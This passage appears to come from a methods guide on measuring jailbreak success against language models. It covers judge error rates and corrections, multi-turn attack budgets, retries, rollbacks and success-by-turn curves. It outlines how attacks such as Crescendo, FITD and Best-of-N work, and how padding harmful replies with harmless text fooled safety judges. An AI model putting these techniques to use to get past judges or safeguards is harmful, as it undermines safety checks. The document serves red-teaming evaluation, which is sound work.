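Suppose a judge scores 1,000 replies from each of two systems, A and B, and 500 of each system's replies are real successes. On A, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, so it counts 380 real successes and 80 false ones, for a measured success rate of 46%. On B, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so it counts 450 real successes and 150 false ones, for a measured success rate of 60%. The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but most are misses on A and false alarms on B.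 A buyer would see a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks. Some attacks attach strings of nonsense to the request, and the target may respond with made-up or meaningless text that a judge counts as a success. Huang and colleagues had to filter out replies that consisted only of an unknown-token or end-of-text marker because their judge was marking them as harmful.

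The judge's errors may also vary with reply length. Measured success rates fell as replies got longer, and Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that this is because extra text at the end of a harmful answer usually makes it harmless. They find judge error a more plausible explanation. If so, fixing reply length, as Mazeika and colleagues did, makes the tests uniform but does not make the verdicts right.

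### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system B this is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, and for system A it is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, which both equal 0.50. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. In practice, the tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set of replies labelled by people.

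The correction is undefined if TPR equals FPR, because the judge then marks real successes and real failures as successes at the same rate, and its verdicts don't help distinguish them. It is also unreliable when the two rates are close. Suppose a tester's estimate of the FPR is two percentage points too low. With system B's judge, the corrected rate would be 50% instead of about 48%. With a judge whose TPR is 0.35 and whose estimated FPR is 0.25, a measured rate of 30% also corrects to 50%, but the correct figure is 37.5%.

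Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on another system can be worse than not correcting them at all. If a tester measures the judge's error rates on system A and uses them for both systems, A's corrected success rate is 50% but B's is (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 73%. The correction widens the false gap between them from 14 points to 23. Testers are often tempted to reuse error rates this way because human labels are expensive.

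Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect with real judges, but on exam questions rather than jailbreaks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from a Mistral model put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a TPR minus FPR of only 0.09 for Gemma against 0.38 for Qwen. When each model had its own error rates, the interval included zero but ran from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

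Another estimator that Fiedler tested, PPI++, works better with a poor judge. It starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the labelled sample. When the judge is poor, that fraction shrinks toward zero, so the estimate stays close to the human-labelled rate. On the biology questions, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, at about 15 points.

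### How often judges are wrong

#### One set of replies, four rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's classifier and three small open-weight chat models as judges on all 596 replies that Mazeika and colleagues had collected to validate the classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as the truth. In the table, precision is the share of replies a judge marked as successes that were real successes, and recall is the same as the TPR.

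| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR (arithmetic) | ASR it would report (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

By the human labels the rate is about 45% (arithmetic). A developer who chose the last judge could announce that attacks almost never work.

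Gao did not tailor the instructions to the chat models or test any of the large commercial models that many papers use, so the low recall may not be typical of language-model judges. The classifier also had an advantage because its makers validated it for this kind of data.

To correct for false positives, Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835 = 44%, which is close to the true rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the reported 8% slightly when it should raise it, because precision doesn't account for successes the judge missed.

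Precision also depends on the share of attacks that actually succeed. Suppose the classifier keeps the same TPR and FPR on a safer target where only 5% of attacks work. It would report a success rate of about 20%, and only about a quarter of those successes would be real. Multiplying the reported rate by the old precision of 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate, whereas the full formula would give 5%. A tester using precision must therefore measure it again for every target, even if the classifier's error rates never change.

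#### Six evaluators with the same model behind them

Mu compared six published judging methods on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. One method was HarmBench's classifier. The other five need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all of them, so differences among those five come mostly from their instructions and procedure.

The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 replies, including refusals. JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongReject on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES also had the lowest false positive rate, at 5.8%. The single-verdict method from JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 81.2%.

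The second set, JailMeter-Eva, leaves out refusals and is harder. JADES led again, with 95.2% agreement and an FPR of 3.9%. JailbreakBench's method agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes. The published figures imply that JailbreakBench's method found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes, so it would report an ASR of 26% when the true rate is 22%. The two rates are close because most of the mistakes cancel out, which might not happen on another target.

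The developers of JADES also created the first set, so JADES's lead there may partly reflect a shared idea of success. The developers of a rival method, JailMeter, created the second set, so the lead there is better evidence. In Mu's results, judges with a structured procedure do better than those that ask for one overall verdict, but both sets are in English and the second contains replies from only one target, GPT-4o mini.

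#### Replies that one judge had already marked

Schwinn and colleagues concluded that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models using 100 of HarmBench's requests, and people labelled 6,642 of the replies. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests and at most 58% of Gemma 27B's. Gao and Mu, by contrast, had found that the same classifier was right about 90% of the time.

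The difference in sampling probably explains most of this disagreement. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to judge only the replies that StrongReject's trained scoring model had marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the scoring model's false positives. People found only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or about 22% (calculated from the counts, because the paper swaps the two percentages). The coin-flip result therefore applies to contested replies, and a judge would be more accurate over a whole test.

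Contested replies still matter a great deal when an attack gets many tries. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes small random changes to the characters of a request and resends it up to 10,000 times. A judge that wrongly marked one in every 1,000 harmless replies as a success would almost certainly record at least one false success in 10,000 tries. In the comparison that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction and the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

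The reversal shows that the original ranking can't be trusted, but the corrected one has problems too. Nobody labelled the replies that the filter had rejected, so the correction could lower a success rate but couldn't add back successes the filter had missed. The correction also treats each broken request as if it rested on one marked reply. With a precision of 20%, one marked reply gives a 20% chance that the request was really broken, but ten independent ones give an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several marked replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

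Using a panel of judges does not reliably prevent errors, because the judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three of the judges misjudged a reply, the fourth was much more likely to misjudge it too.

### False successes add up over turns

False positives also accumulate within a conversation. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 5% per reply, and the tester counts a five-turn conversation as a success if the judge marks any reply as harmful. If no reply is harmful, the chance that the judge marks none of them is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The tester would wrongly count the other 22.6% of these conversations as successes. With ten turns, the share wrongly counted rises to 40.1%.

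This assumes that the errors are independent, but within a conversation they probably aren't. A judge that misclassifies a harmless story about a robbery in the second turn may well misclassify the continuation in the third. If the errors always occurred together, the rate for the conversation would stay at 5%. The real figure is likely to be in between, and finding it requires labeling whole conversations.

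A judge that looks acceptable in a single-turn test can create a difference between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Suppose exactly 10% of attempts succeed in both kinds of test, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 per reply. The single-turn test would report a success rate of 13.5%. A five-turn test that counts a conversation as a success if the judge marks any reply as harmful would report 29.5%, assuming that the judge's errors are independent and each successful conversation contains one harmful reply. The reported rate more than doubles even though the model's behaviour is the same.

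The false positive rate per reply may also be higher in conversations, because an attacker who escalates gradually begins with questions that the target should answer. In the film example, a refusal-keyword judge would mark the first reply, the list of suspects, as a success. If one marked reply is enough for the whole conversation to count as a jailbreak, this judge would count nearly every conversation that opens innocently.

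*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with human ratings in a multi-turn test that used scripted conversations of two to six turns. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the conversations' attack success rate was 83.3% when judged by Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and 26.6% when judged by a GPT model. With two newer judges, it was 73.5% and 43.9%. The choice of judge also changed which of two older sets of conversations appeared more effective against this model.

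Error rates varied just as widely by target. Llama Guard's FPR was 60% on the DeepSeek model and zero on GPT-4.1-mini, while the GPT judge agreed with the human labels on 13.4% of the DeepSeek model's replies and 91.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's. These figures are consistent with a check of 149 replies per target. Only 15 of the DeepSeek model's replies were harmless by the human labels, so the 60% FPR works out to nine mistakes.

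This is not enough for a correction. On the same reconstruction, Llama Guard's TPR on the DeepSeek model was about 81%, and putting both rates into the formula changes 83.3% to 109%, which is impossible. The GPT judge's results are even stranger, since it marked about 3% of the checked replies as successes but 26.6% in the main test. Either the checked replies were not representative or the judge was set up differently. The paper names a different GPT model for each task, which would fit the second explanation.

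### The last reply or the whole conversation

A judge can score only the last reply, each reply separately, or the whole conversation at once. Scoring only the last reply avoids the false positives that accumulate when each reply is judged separately, but it misses an attack that worked in an earlier turn if the target refused in the last one.

Judging each reply separately catches that case but can miss harm that arises only from several replies together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where one message is enough to realise the harmful intent, from decomposition, where it takes several messages together. In the harder version of its test, every other sub-request is harmless and unrelated to the goal, which makes the connection more difficult to see. The film attacker's questions about alibis and the sequel are a mild example of decomposition.

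*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* is about monitoring rather than scoring attacks, but a judge faces the same difficulty. All six evaluators in Mu's comparison take one request and one response. To use them on a conversation, a tester has to pick one reply or join several, and the combined text may exceed the length the judge was set up for. Gao, for instance, cut off every reply after 512 tokens.

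Models' internal activity provides some evidence for judging an attempt on the whole conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured how well this activity separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. Separation was best with the full conversation and generally worse when the researchers removed the history and compressed the exchange into one message. They did not test judges' verdicts, so the result shows that the history contains useful information but leaves open whether a judge would use it well.

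Judging the whole transcript also adds a source of error, because it contains the attacker's words as well as the target's. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user tried one at any point, and others only if the assistant produced forbidden content. A classifier trained on the first kind of dataset could count an attack as successful even though the target refused every time.

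In a multi-turn test, it is sensible to give the judge the original request and the full conversation, and ask whether the target's replies together supplied what was requested. Anything the attacker already knew or wrote herself doesn't count. If the tester also wants to know when the attack succeeded, the judge can identify the turn once it has reached its verdict. Judging the conversation once, rather than judging each reply, gives the judge only one chance to raise a false alarm, though a false alarm may be more likely on a long transcript than on a single reply.

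### Judges that someone tries to fool

The error rates so far describe accidental mistakes, but people can also cause mistakes deliberately. Gao added harmless text around replies that a judge had correctly marked as harmful, leaving the harmful part unchanged. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the three chat models' verdicts but only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. But an attack that used the classifier's downloadable weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful.

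Some attacks use a judge's scores to decide what to try next, and one of the five in Schwinn and colleagues' study does so directly. Such an attack may raise the score without making the reply any more harmful, even if nobody intends it to. The final verdict should come from a judge that played no part in the attack, preferably one from a different model family, since a model that acts as both attacker and scorer may score its own work too highly.

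### How to check a judge

A judge's published accuracy was measured on someone else's targets and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method. Errors also grow over turns, which is a reason to report single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. The following procedure does both.

1. Write down what counts as a success, with examples of borderline replies. Then fix everything about the judge: its version, instructions, score threshold, length limit, and whether it reads one reply or the whole conversation.
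2. Run the test and keep every reply. For each combination of target and kind of test, draw one random sample from the attempts the judge marked as successes and another from those it marked as failures. If the purpose is to compare attacks, do this for each attack too.
3. Have at least two people label the samples without seeing the judge's verdict or the target's name. They should apply the written standard to the same unit as the judge, so if one verdict covers a conversation, they read the conversation. Report how often they agreed before resolving their differences.
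4. Calculate the TPR and FPR, weighting each sample by the size of the group it came from. Suppose the judge marked 300 of 1,000 conversations as successes, and people label 100 from each group. They confirm 80 of the marked ones and find 10 real successes among the unmarked. Scaled up, that is 240 of the 300 and 70 of the 700, so the true rate is about 31%, the TPR is 240 out of 310, or 77%, and the FPR is 60 out of 690, or 8.7% (arithmetic).
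5. Look at TPR minus FPR for each combination, and at how much it differs between those you intend to compare. Fiedler advises reporting both with confidence intervals. If the first is close to zero, replace the judge or rely on the human labels.
6. Correct each rate with its own error rates and publish it next to the uncorrected one. If people labelled only a handful of real failures, as for the DeepSeek model, label more before correcting anything.
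7. Repeat the check when the target, the attack, the number of turns or the judge's version changes.

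## Running a multi-turn test under a fixed budget

A single-turn test needs little more than a set of requests and a judge. A multi-turn test also needs rules for who writes the messages, how many the attacker may send, what happens after a refusal and when the conversation ends. All of these rules can change the attack success rate, but a label such as "five-turn test" specifies only the message limit.

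### Who writes the messages

The tester can write all the messages in advance or let the attacker read each reply before writing the next. A fixed script sends every target the same messages, so other testers can repeat it exactly, but it can't adjust to an unexpected reply. A script therefore tends to succeed less often than an adaptive attacker who sends the same number of messages.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn attacks. Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) and ActorBreaker plan their messages before the conversation starts and reword the ones that fail. Crescendo and XTeaming write each message after reading the replies so far. When all five had the same small budget and the same strict judging, Crescendo and XTeaming had the two highest success rates on each of four targets. This fits the idea that reading the replies helps, although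 the attacks also differ in other ways.

An adaptive attacker can be a person or a language model. A person can't repeat a test from the same starting point, so rates from human testers are hard to reproduce. A model is cheaper and easier to rerun, but its ability matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models on 50 HarmBench requests. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and success dropped sharply once the target outscored the attacker. Three of the four attacks were single-turn, so the study doesn't isolate what a stronger attacker gains in a conversation, but it is still a good reason to name the attacker model next to any rate. A laboratory that uses the same attacker for years will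 probably see its rates fall as the targets improve, even if an up-to-date attacker could break the new models as easily as the old ones.

A model can also refuse to play the attacker. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 declined about 85% of requests to write an attack. A Llama model trained to attack started to abandon its objective after about 15 turns in trial runs of up to 30 turns, and eventually thanked the target for its "thoughtful insights". Both failures make the target look safer than it is, because the test counts turns with no attack as failed attacks.

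### Turns, retries, restarts and rollbacks

If a success at any turn counts, raising the cap on turns per conversation can't lower the attack success rate unless the attacker changes its early messages to suit a longer conversation.

A retry repeats the same turn, usually with a reworded message after a refusal. A restart begins a new conversation about the same request, often with a different plan, so a test with up to nine restarts is in effect a best-of-10 test. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) allowed ten plans of up to ten turns each against AI agents that use tools, or up to 100 turns per prompt. When they allowed only five plans, the average score for how much of the harmful task the agents completed was 9.4% lower, so the last five plans added much less than the first five.

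After a refusal, the attacker can leave the refused exchange in the conversation or delete it, which is called rolling back. If she leaves it, the target's input still includes the refusal when it answers the reworded message, so the retry is just another turn. Rolling back is easy through a typical API because the attacker's program sends the conversation history with each call and can leave parts out. A chat product usually keeps the history itself and may not let users remove an exchange, so a rate measured with rollbacks could overstate what an attacker can do in the product.

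The size of this effect is unclear. In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, which left refusals in the history, the 11 unsuccessful conversations settled into refusals by rounds six to ten. This is consistent with a target sticking to its earlier refusals, but the pilot did not test rollbacks for comparison. Rollbacks also hide some of the attacker's effort, since the final transcript can show five exchanges when the target answered twenty messages.

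### When to stop and which reply counts

Many adaptive attacks stop at the first reply that a judge inside the attack accepts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SEMA-Auto* that a language-model judge's verdicts can vary even at a temperature of zero, so an attack that checks every turn may stop at a reply the judge accepted by chance. This is another reason to leave the final verdict to a separate judge.

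A stricter final judge creates the opposite problem. Suppose the judge inside the attack accepts a vague reply at turn two of five, so the attacker stops. If the final judge then rejects that reply, the test records a failure, even though the attacker might have succeeded in the three remaining turns. A tester can avoid both problems by running every conversation to the cap and having a separate judge grade the saved replies, but this takes more queries.

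The tester also has to choose between counting a success at any turn and counting only the last reply. For the same conversations and verdicts, the any-turn rate can't be lower than the last-reply rate. The two rates are nearly the same for an attack that stops when it succeeds, because its last reply is the successful one. A fixed script continues after a success, and Feng and colleagues point out that its later messages may push the target back toward refusing. Counting only the last reply therefore puts scripts at a disadvantage.

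### Counting the queries

The fairest simple measure of budget is the total number of queries to the target for each request, including those whose replies the attacker discarded. For an attack that runs one conversation at a time, the maximum is:

queries = turns × (1 + retries per turn) × (1 + restarts)

Two tests can both have five turns and differ by a factor of twelve.

| | Test A | Test B |
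|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 5 | 5 |
| Retries per turn | 0 | 3 |
| Restarts | 0 | 2 |
| Maximum queries per request | 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 |

If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, the measured success rate would be about 5% in Test A and about 45% in Test B. Some attacks run several conversations in parallel. For these, *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) adds up the number of parallel conversations at each turn, so three conversations of five turns count as 15 queries.

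Zhang and colleagues limit both turns and "interactions". An interaction is one exchange with the target plus the steps around it. Their small budget allows 10 interactions and their large budget allows 50, both with a limit of five turns. The cap on interactions is necessary because the other limits multiply. Under the large budget, XTeaming can use up to ten plans and three retries per turn, which would allow 200 queries without the cap (10 plans × 5 turns × 4 attempts).

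Some queries are easy to miss when counting toward the budget. Chain of Attack asks the target to answer each message a second time without the conversation history, to see how much the history changed the reply. FITD's original code queried the target directly to check for refusals. Zhang and colleagues removed that check from a later experiment because it bypassed their framework. They don't report removing it from the budget comparison, so FITD may have made some uncounted queries in that comparison.

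Attacks often use fewer queries than the cap allows because they stop when they succeed, so testers should report the average number used as well as the cap. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per request by the ASR, which gives the budget used per success. If one attack uses 5 queries per request and succeeds on 10% of requests, each success takes 50 queries. If another uses 45 and succeeds on 45%, each success takes 100, so it is half as efficient despite its much higher ASR.

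### Five attacks, two budgets and three judges

Zhang and colleagues ran the five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the attacker's messages in every run. With the large budget, each attack used settings based on its original paper. With the small budget, each attack could retry a turn at most three times and could not restart.

They also counted successes in two ways. One count used the judge assigned to each attack, and the other required three judges to agree. These are the rates on GPT-5, in per cent:

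| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all three judges | Small budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo moves from the lowest rate in the first column to the second highest in the last because its rate falls by only about 6 points, while the others fall much further. FITD has the highest rate with the small budget and its own judge, but the lowest when all three judges must agree. The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from 57 points in the first column to about 18 in the last.

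The budget mattered most for attacks that rely on restarts or repeated backtracking. Across the four targets, the smaller budget lowered ActorBreaker's rate by 20 to 36 points, XTeaming's by 16 to 31 and Chain of Attack's by 12 to 35, as measured by each attack's own judge. FITD's rate fell by at most 7.5 points. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose by 5 points. This is probably chance, because a smaller budget shouldn't help an attack and 5 points is only eight requests out of 159.

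With the large budget, requiring all three judges to agree lowered FITD's success rate by 59 to 69 percentage points and Chain of Attack's by 42 to 60, but Crescendo's by less than 10. FITD and Chain of Attack came with lenient yes-or-no judges, while the other three attacks used a five-point scale.

The strict rates, which require all three judges to agree, are not the true ones either. Requiring agreement can only lower a rate, and all three judges ran on GPT-4o, so they may share mistakes. An attack with a lenient judge may also have stopped before it got a reply that all three would have counted as a success, so FITD's 12% could understate what it would achieve if it kept going. The ranking of attacks also still depends on the budget. Under the strict rates, ActorBreaker beats Crescendo on GPT-5 with the large budget but loses to it with the small one.

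### Success by turn

A tester can report the rate at every cap up to the one used. Li and colleagues define t* as the turn of the first success. The cumulative success rate S(t) is then the share of conversations with t* no later than t:

S(t) = conversations with a first success at or before turn t ÷ all conversations

In survival analysis, S(t) usually means the opposite, the share of cases in which the event has not happened yet.

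Suppose two models have these curves in a ten-turn test:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 36% | 39% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 2% | 8% | 18% | 29% | 40% | 62% |

With a cap of three turns, A looks more than twice as vulnerable as B. With five turns they tie, and with ten B looks worse. Reporting the rates at only one cap would therefore mislead readers about how A and B compare at the others. The provider can also see from the curves that nearly all the successes against A come in the first three turns, while B's rate is still rising after turn five and might exceed 62% in a longer test.

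Published curves can be very steep at the start. In *PsychJail* (2026), which used 543 prompts on each of four targets, the median successful turn was the first and the curves were flat by turn five. Its attacker was trained with a reward for early success, so the curves partly reflect that training. Owiredu-Ashley's pilot ran 15 conversations, too few to say much about any model. Three succeeded in round one and one in round two, so S(1) was 20% and S(t) was 27% from round two to round ten. A curve depends on both the attacker and the target, so a slower attacker could produce a different one on the same model.

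The hazard is the chance of a first success at a given turn among conversations that have not succeeded yet. For A it falls from 30% at turn one to about 9% at turn two (6 ÷ 70), while for B it rises from 2% at turn one to about 15% at turn five (11 ÷ 71). A falling hazard doesn't prove that the target becomes more cautious, because the easy requests succeed first, so the remaining ones are harder.

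A curve over turns doesn't show retries or restarts, so if an attack uses them, the horizontal axis should show queries instead. Talokar and colleagues plot success against the number of plans tried, and add up the curve's values over all the plans so that earlier successes count for more. The same sum over the first five turns is 1.85 for model A and 0.97 for model B, even though both have the same success rate at turn five. But the sum also depends on where the tester stops adding.

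Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with up to 15 full runs per request. Crescendo's way of writing messages reached a high attack success rate within the first few runs, while XTeaming's took more runs to reach about the same rate. A test limited to two or three runs would therefore have shown a clear advantage for Crescendo that almost disappears after 15.

### Conversations that end early

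A conversation that stops because the jailbreak succeeded counts as a success at every later turn. One that reaches the turn limit without success counts as a failure in the success rate at that limit, but it is right-censored, meaning that its outcome after that point is unknown. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which is about agents and not jailbreaks, treats runs that reach its 20-step limit as right-censored.

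Some conversations end before the turn cap for reasons unrelated to the target's safety, such as a network error or an attacker model that refuses to continue. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations capped at two turns. Twenty succeed at turn one, another 20 crash before turn two, and 15 of the remaining 60 succeed at turn two.

- Counting the crashes as failures gives 35%.
- Leaving them out gives 35 ÷ 80, or 44%. This is too high, because in this example only conversations that had not yet succeeded could crash.
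- The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Talokar and colleagues use for their curves, counts each conversation only for as long as it was running. After turn one, 80% have not succeeded, and 75% of those still running also resist turn two, so the estimated success rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%.

The 40% estimate depends on the assumption that the crashed conversations would have gone like the others. That is reasonable for random network errors but doubtful for attacker refusals, which may depend on the target. All three attacker refusals in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect was probably small, because they took up three of Gemini's 41 rounds (calculated from the average length), but more refusals could distort a comparison between models. If the cause of the crashes is uncertain, the tester can report a range. In the example, the range is 35% (if every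 crashed conversation would have failed) to 55% (if every one would have succeeded).

If the provider's system ends the conversation or blocks the account, the safeguard has worked, and the tester should not record a crash. The conversation counts as a failure through to the cap, unless the budget allows a restart. An attacker that gives up has also failed, because deciding when to stop is part of the attack.

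### What to log

Owiredu-Ashley's log has an entry for every round, with the message, the reply, each judge's score and reasons, and whether a model was judging its own reply. For a test with retries and restarts, the log should contain:

- **Position:** the request, restart, turn and retry numbers of every query, and the query it branched from
- **Text:** the full message and reply, and the exact history sent with them, including any exchange that the attacker or the software removed
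- **Extra queries:** every call to the target outside the main conversation
- **Verdicts:** each judge's score for every reply, and whether the attacker saw it
- **Settings:** the versions and temperatures of the target, attacker and judges, and all the limits
- **Ending:** the reason each conversation stopped

The reason a run ended needs its own field because the number of turns doesn't always reveal it. *VAST* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out attacks, uses separate labels for runs that reached their turn limit and runs that used up their request budget. If the conversation becomes too long for the model, VAST's software removes the oldest exchanges and tries again. If that also fails, the run ends with an error and no label. A jailbreak test should record both the removal and the error, since removing the start of the conversation changes the attack on the target.

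With such a log, anyone can switch between any-turn and last-turn scoring, apply another judge, or calculate the rate for fewer turns or queries. Results for a smaller budget are approximate if the attacker was told its limit, because an attacker with only five turns might have moved faster than one with ten. The log can't be used to calculate results for a larger budget. If an attack stopped because of one judge's verdict and a later judge rejects that verdict, the log also can't show what would have happened had the attack continued.

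## Separating the effect of turns from the effect of extra attempts

An attack that succeeds on 30% of requests with one message may succeed on 60% in conversations of up to five turns. The target may become more likely to comply as a conversation goes on, or the attacker may simply have benefited from five chances instead of one. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity when one multi-turn attack beats another. The higher success rate may come from better messages, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or just a longer search.

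### When the design guarantees a higher rate

In one common design, the multi-turn test's expected success rate can't be lower than the single-turn test's. This is because both tests use the same requests, target settings and judge, and the attacker writes the first message in the same way, but the multi-turn test counts a success at any turn.

To prove this, take one request and let A₁ be the event that the judge marks the first reply as a success, A₂ the same for the second reply, and so on up to turn T. The single-turn attempt succeeds if A₁ happens. The multi-turn attempt succeeds if at least one of the events happens, which includes every case in which A₁ does. Therefore:

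P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_T) ≥ P(A₁)

The first turn is identical in the two tests, so P(A₁) is the same in both. The inequality holds for every request, so it also holds for the average over all requests. The expected gap is S(T) − S(1), the share of conversations whose first success comes after turn one, which can't be negative. Separate runs of the two tests could still show a higher single-turn success rate by chance.

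The proof does not depend on how the target handles a conversation. It would hold for a target that ignored all earlier messages, and even for one that became more cautious with every turn. So a positive gap in this design is not evidence that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards.

The guarantee no longer applies if the multi-turn attack opens with an innocent question, as Crescendo does, because the first turns then differ. It also fails if only the last reply counts. *SEMA* (2026), an attack that writes its whole script before the conversation starts, scores only the last reply in both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so each attempt has one scored reply. It reports that its attack has the highest one-attempt success rate of those compared, for every combination of test set, target and judge. Since the scoring rule didn't guarantee that lead, it is better evidence that earlier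 turns can help, though some of the lead may come from *SEMA*'s specially trained attacker.

### Four arms

A tester who wants to know what causes a higher success rate can run four versions of the attack, called arms, with the same requests, target settings and judge. Three arms each use a total of K queries per request. The fourth, called the single arm, is a baseline that uses one query per request.

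| Arm | What the target receives | Queries per request | What the arm adds to the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One message | 1 | – |
| Repeated | The same message K times, each in a new conversation | K | Extra chances |
| Adapted | K messages, each revised in light of earlier replies and sent in a new conversation | K | Adaptation |
| Conversation | K messages in one conversation, revised in the same way | K | Conversation history |

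Suppose K is 5 and the four rates are 20%, 45%, 60% and 65%. A study with only the single and conversation arms would report that multi-turn attacks add 45 percentage points. With all four arms, the tester can attribute 25 of those points to extra chances, 15 to adaptation and 5 to history. The tester doesn't have to run separate queries for the single arm, because the per-attempt rate in the repeated arm can be used instead.

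The difference between the adapted and conversation arms isolates the effect of history only if the attacker has the same information in both. In the adapted arm, the attacker should see every earlier message and reply, even though the target sees only the newest message. The attacker should also know that the target can't see the rest, so that it can restate any context the message needs. In the film example, asking which of "those two" characters is free in the sequel would fail in a new conversation because the target wouldn't know who they are. The attacker could fix that by adding one sentence, so the failure would be little evidence of the value of history.

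Adaptation also changes the wording, and new wording might help even if the attacker ignored the replies. An extra arm with K random rewordings would separate the two effects. How much of the gain is credited to adaptation and how much to the conversation can also depend on which one the arms add first, since adaptation might help more inside a conversation than outside it. An arm with a fixed script in one conversation would help to check this.

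The judge should have the same number of chances to make a mistake in each of the three arms with K queries. If it scores each reply separately in the repeated and adapted arms but scores a conversation only once, false alarms will inflate the success rates in those two arms and hide part of any history effect. One solution is to show the judge all K replies to a request together, in all three arms, and ask whether they jointly supply what the attacker wanted. This is also realistic, because an attacker can combine replies from separate conversations.

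### From 35% to 86%

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reported one of the larger gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. In its attack, a language model rewrites a harmful request and revises it each time the target refuses. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% of the time with up to five. The attack stopped at its first success.

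Extra attempts could explain nearly all of this gap or none of it. If every request had an independent 35% chance of success on each try, the success rate after five tries would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88.4%. If 35% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, it would still be 35%.

These are the two extremes for independent repetition. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This curve flattens as p rises, so for a fixed average p, the five-try rate is highest when all requests have the same p and lowest when every p is either 0 or 1. In an intermediate case, 20% of requests always succeed and the others succeed on 18.75% of tries. The one-try rate is again 35%, and the five-try rate is about 72%.

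So the conversation's 86% could be anywhere from 51 points better than plain repetition to 2.4 points worse. The 35% and 86% figures can't narrow that range; only testing repeated single-turn attempts on the same requests could.

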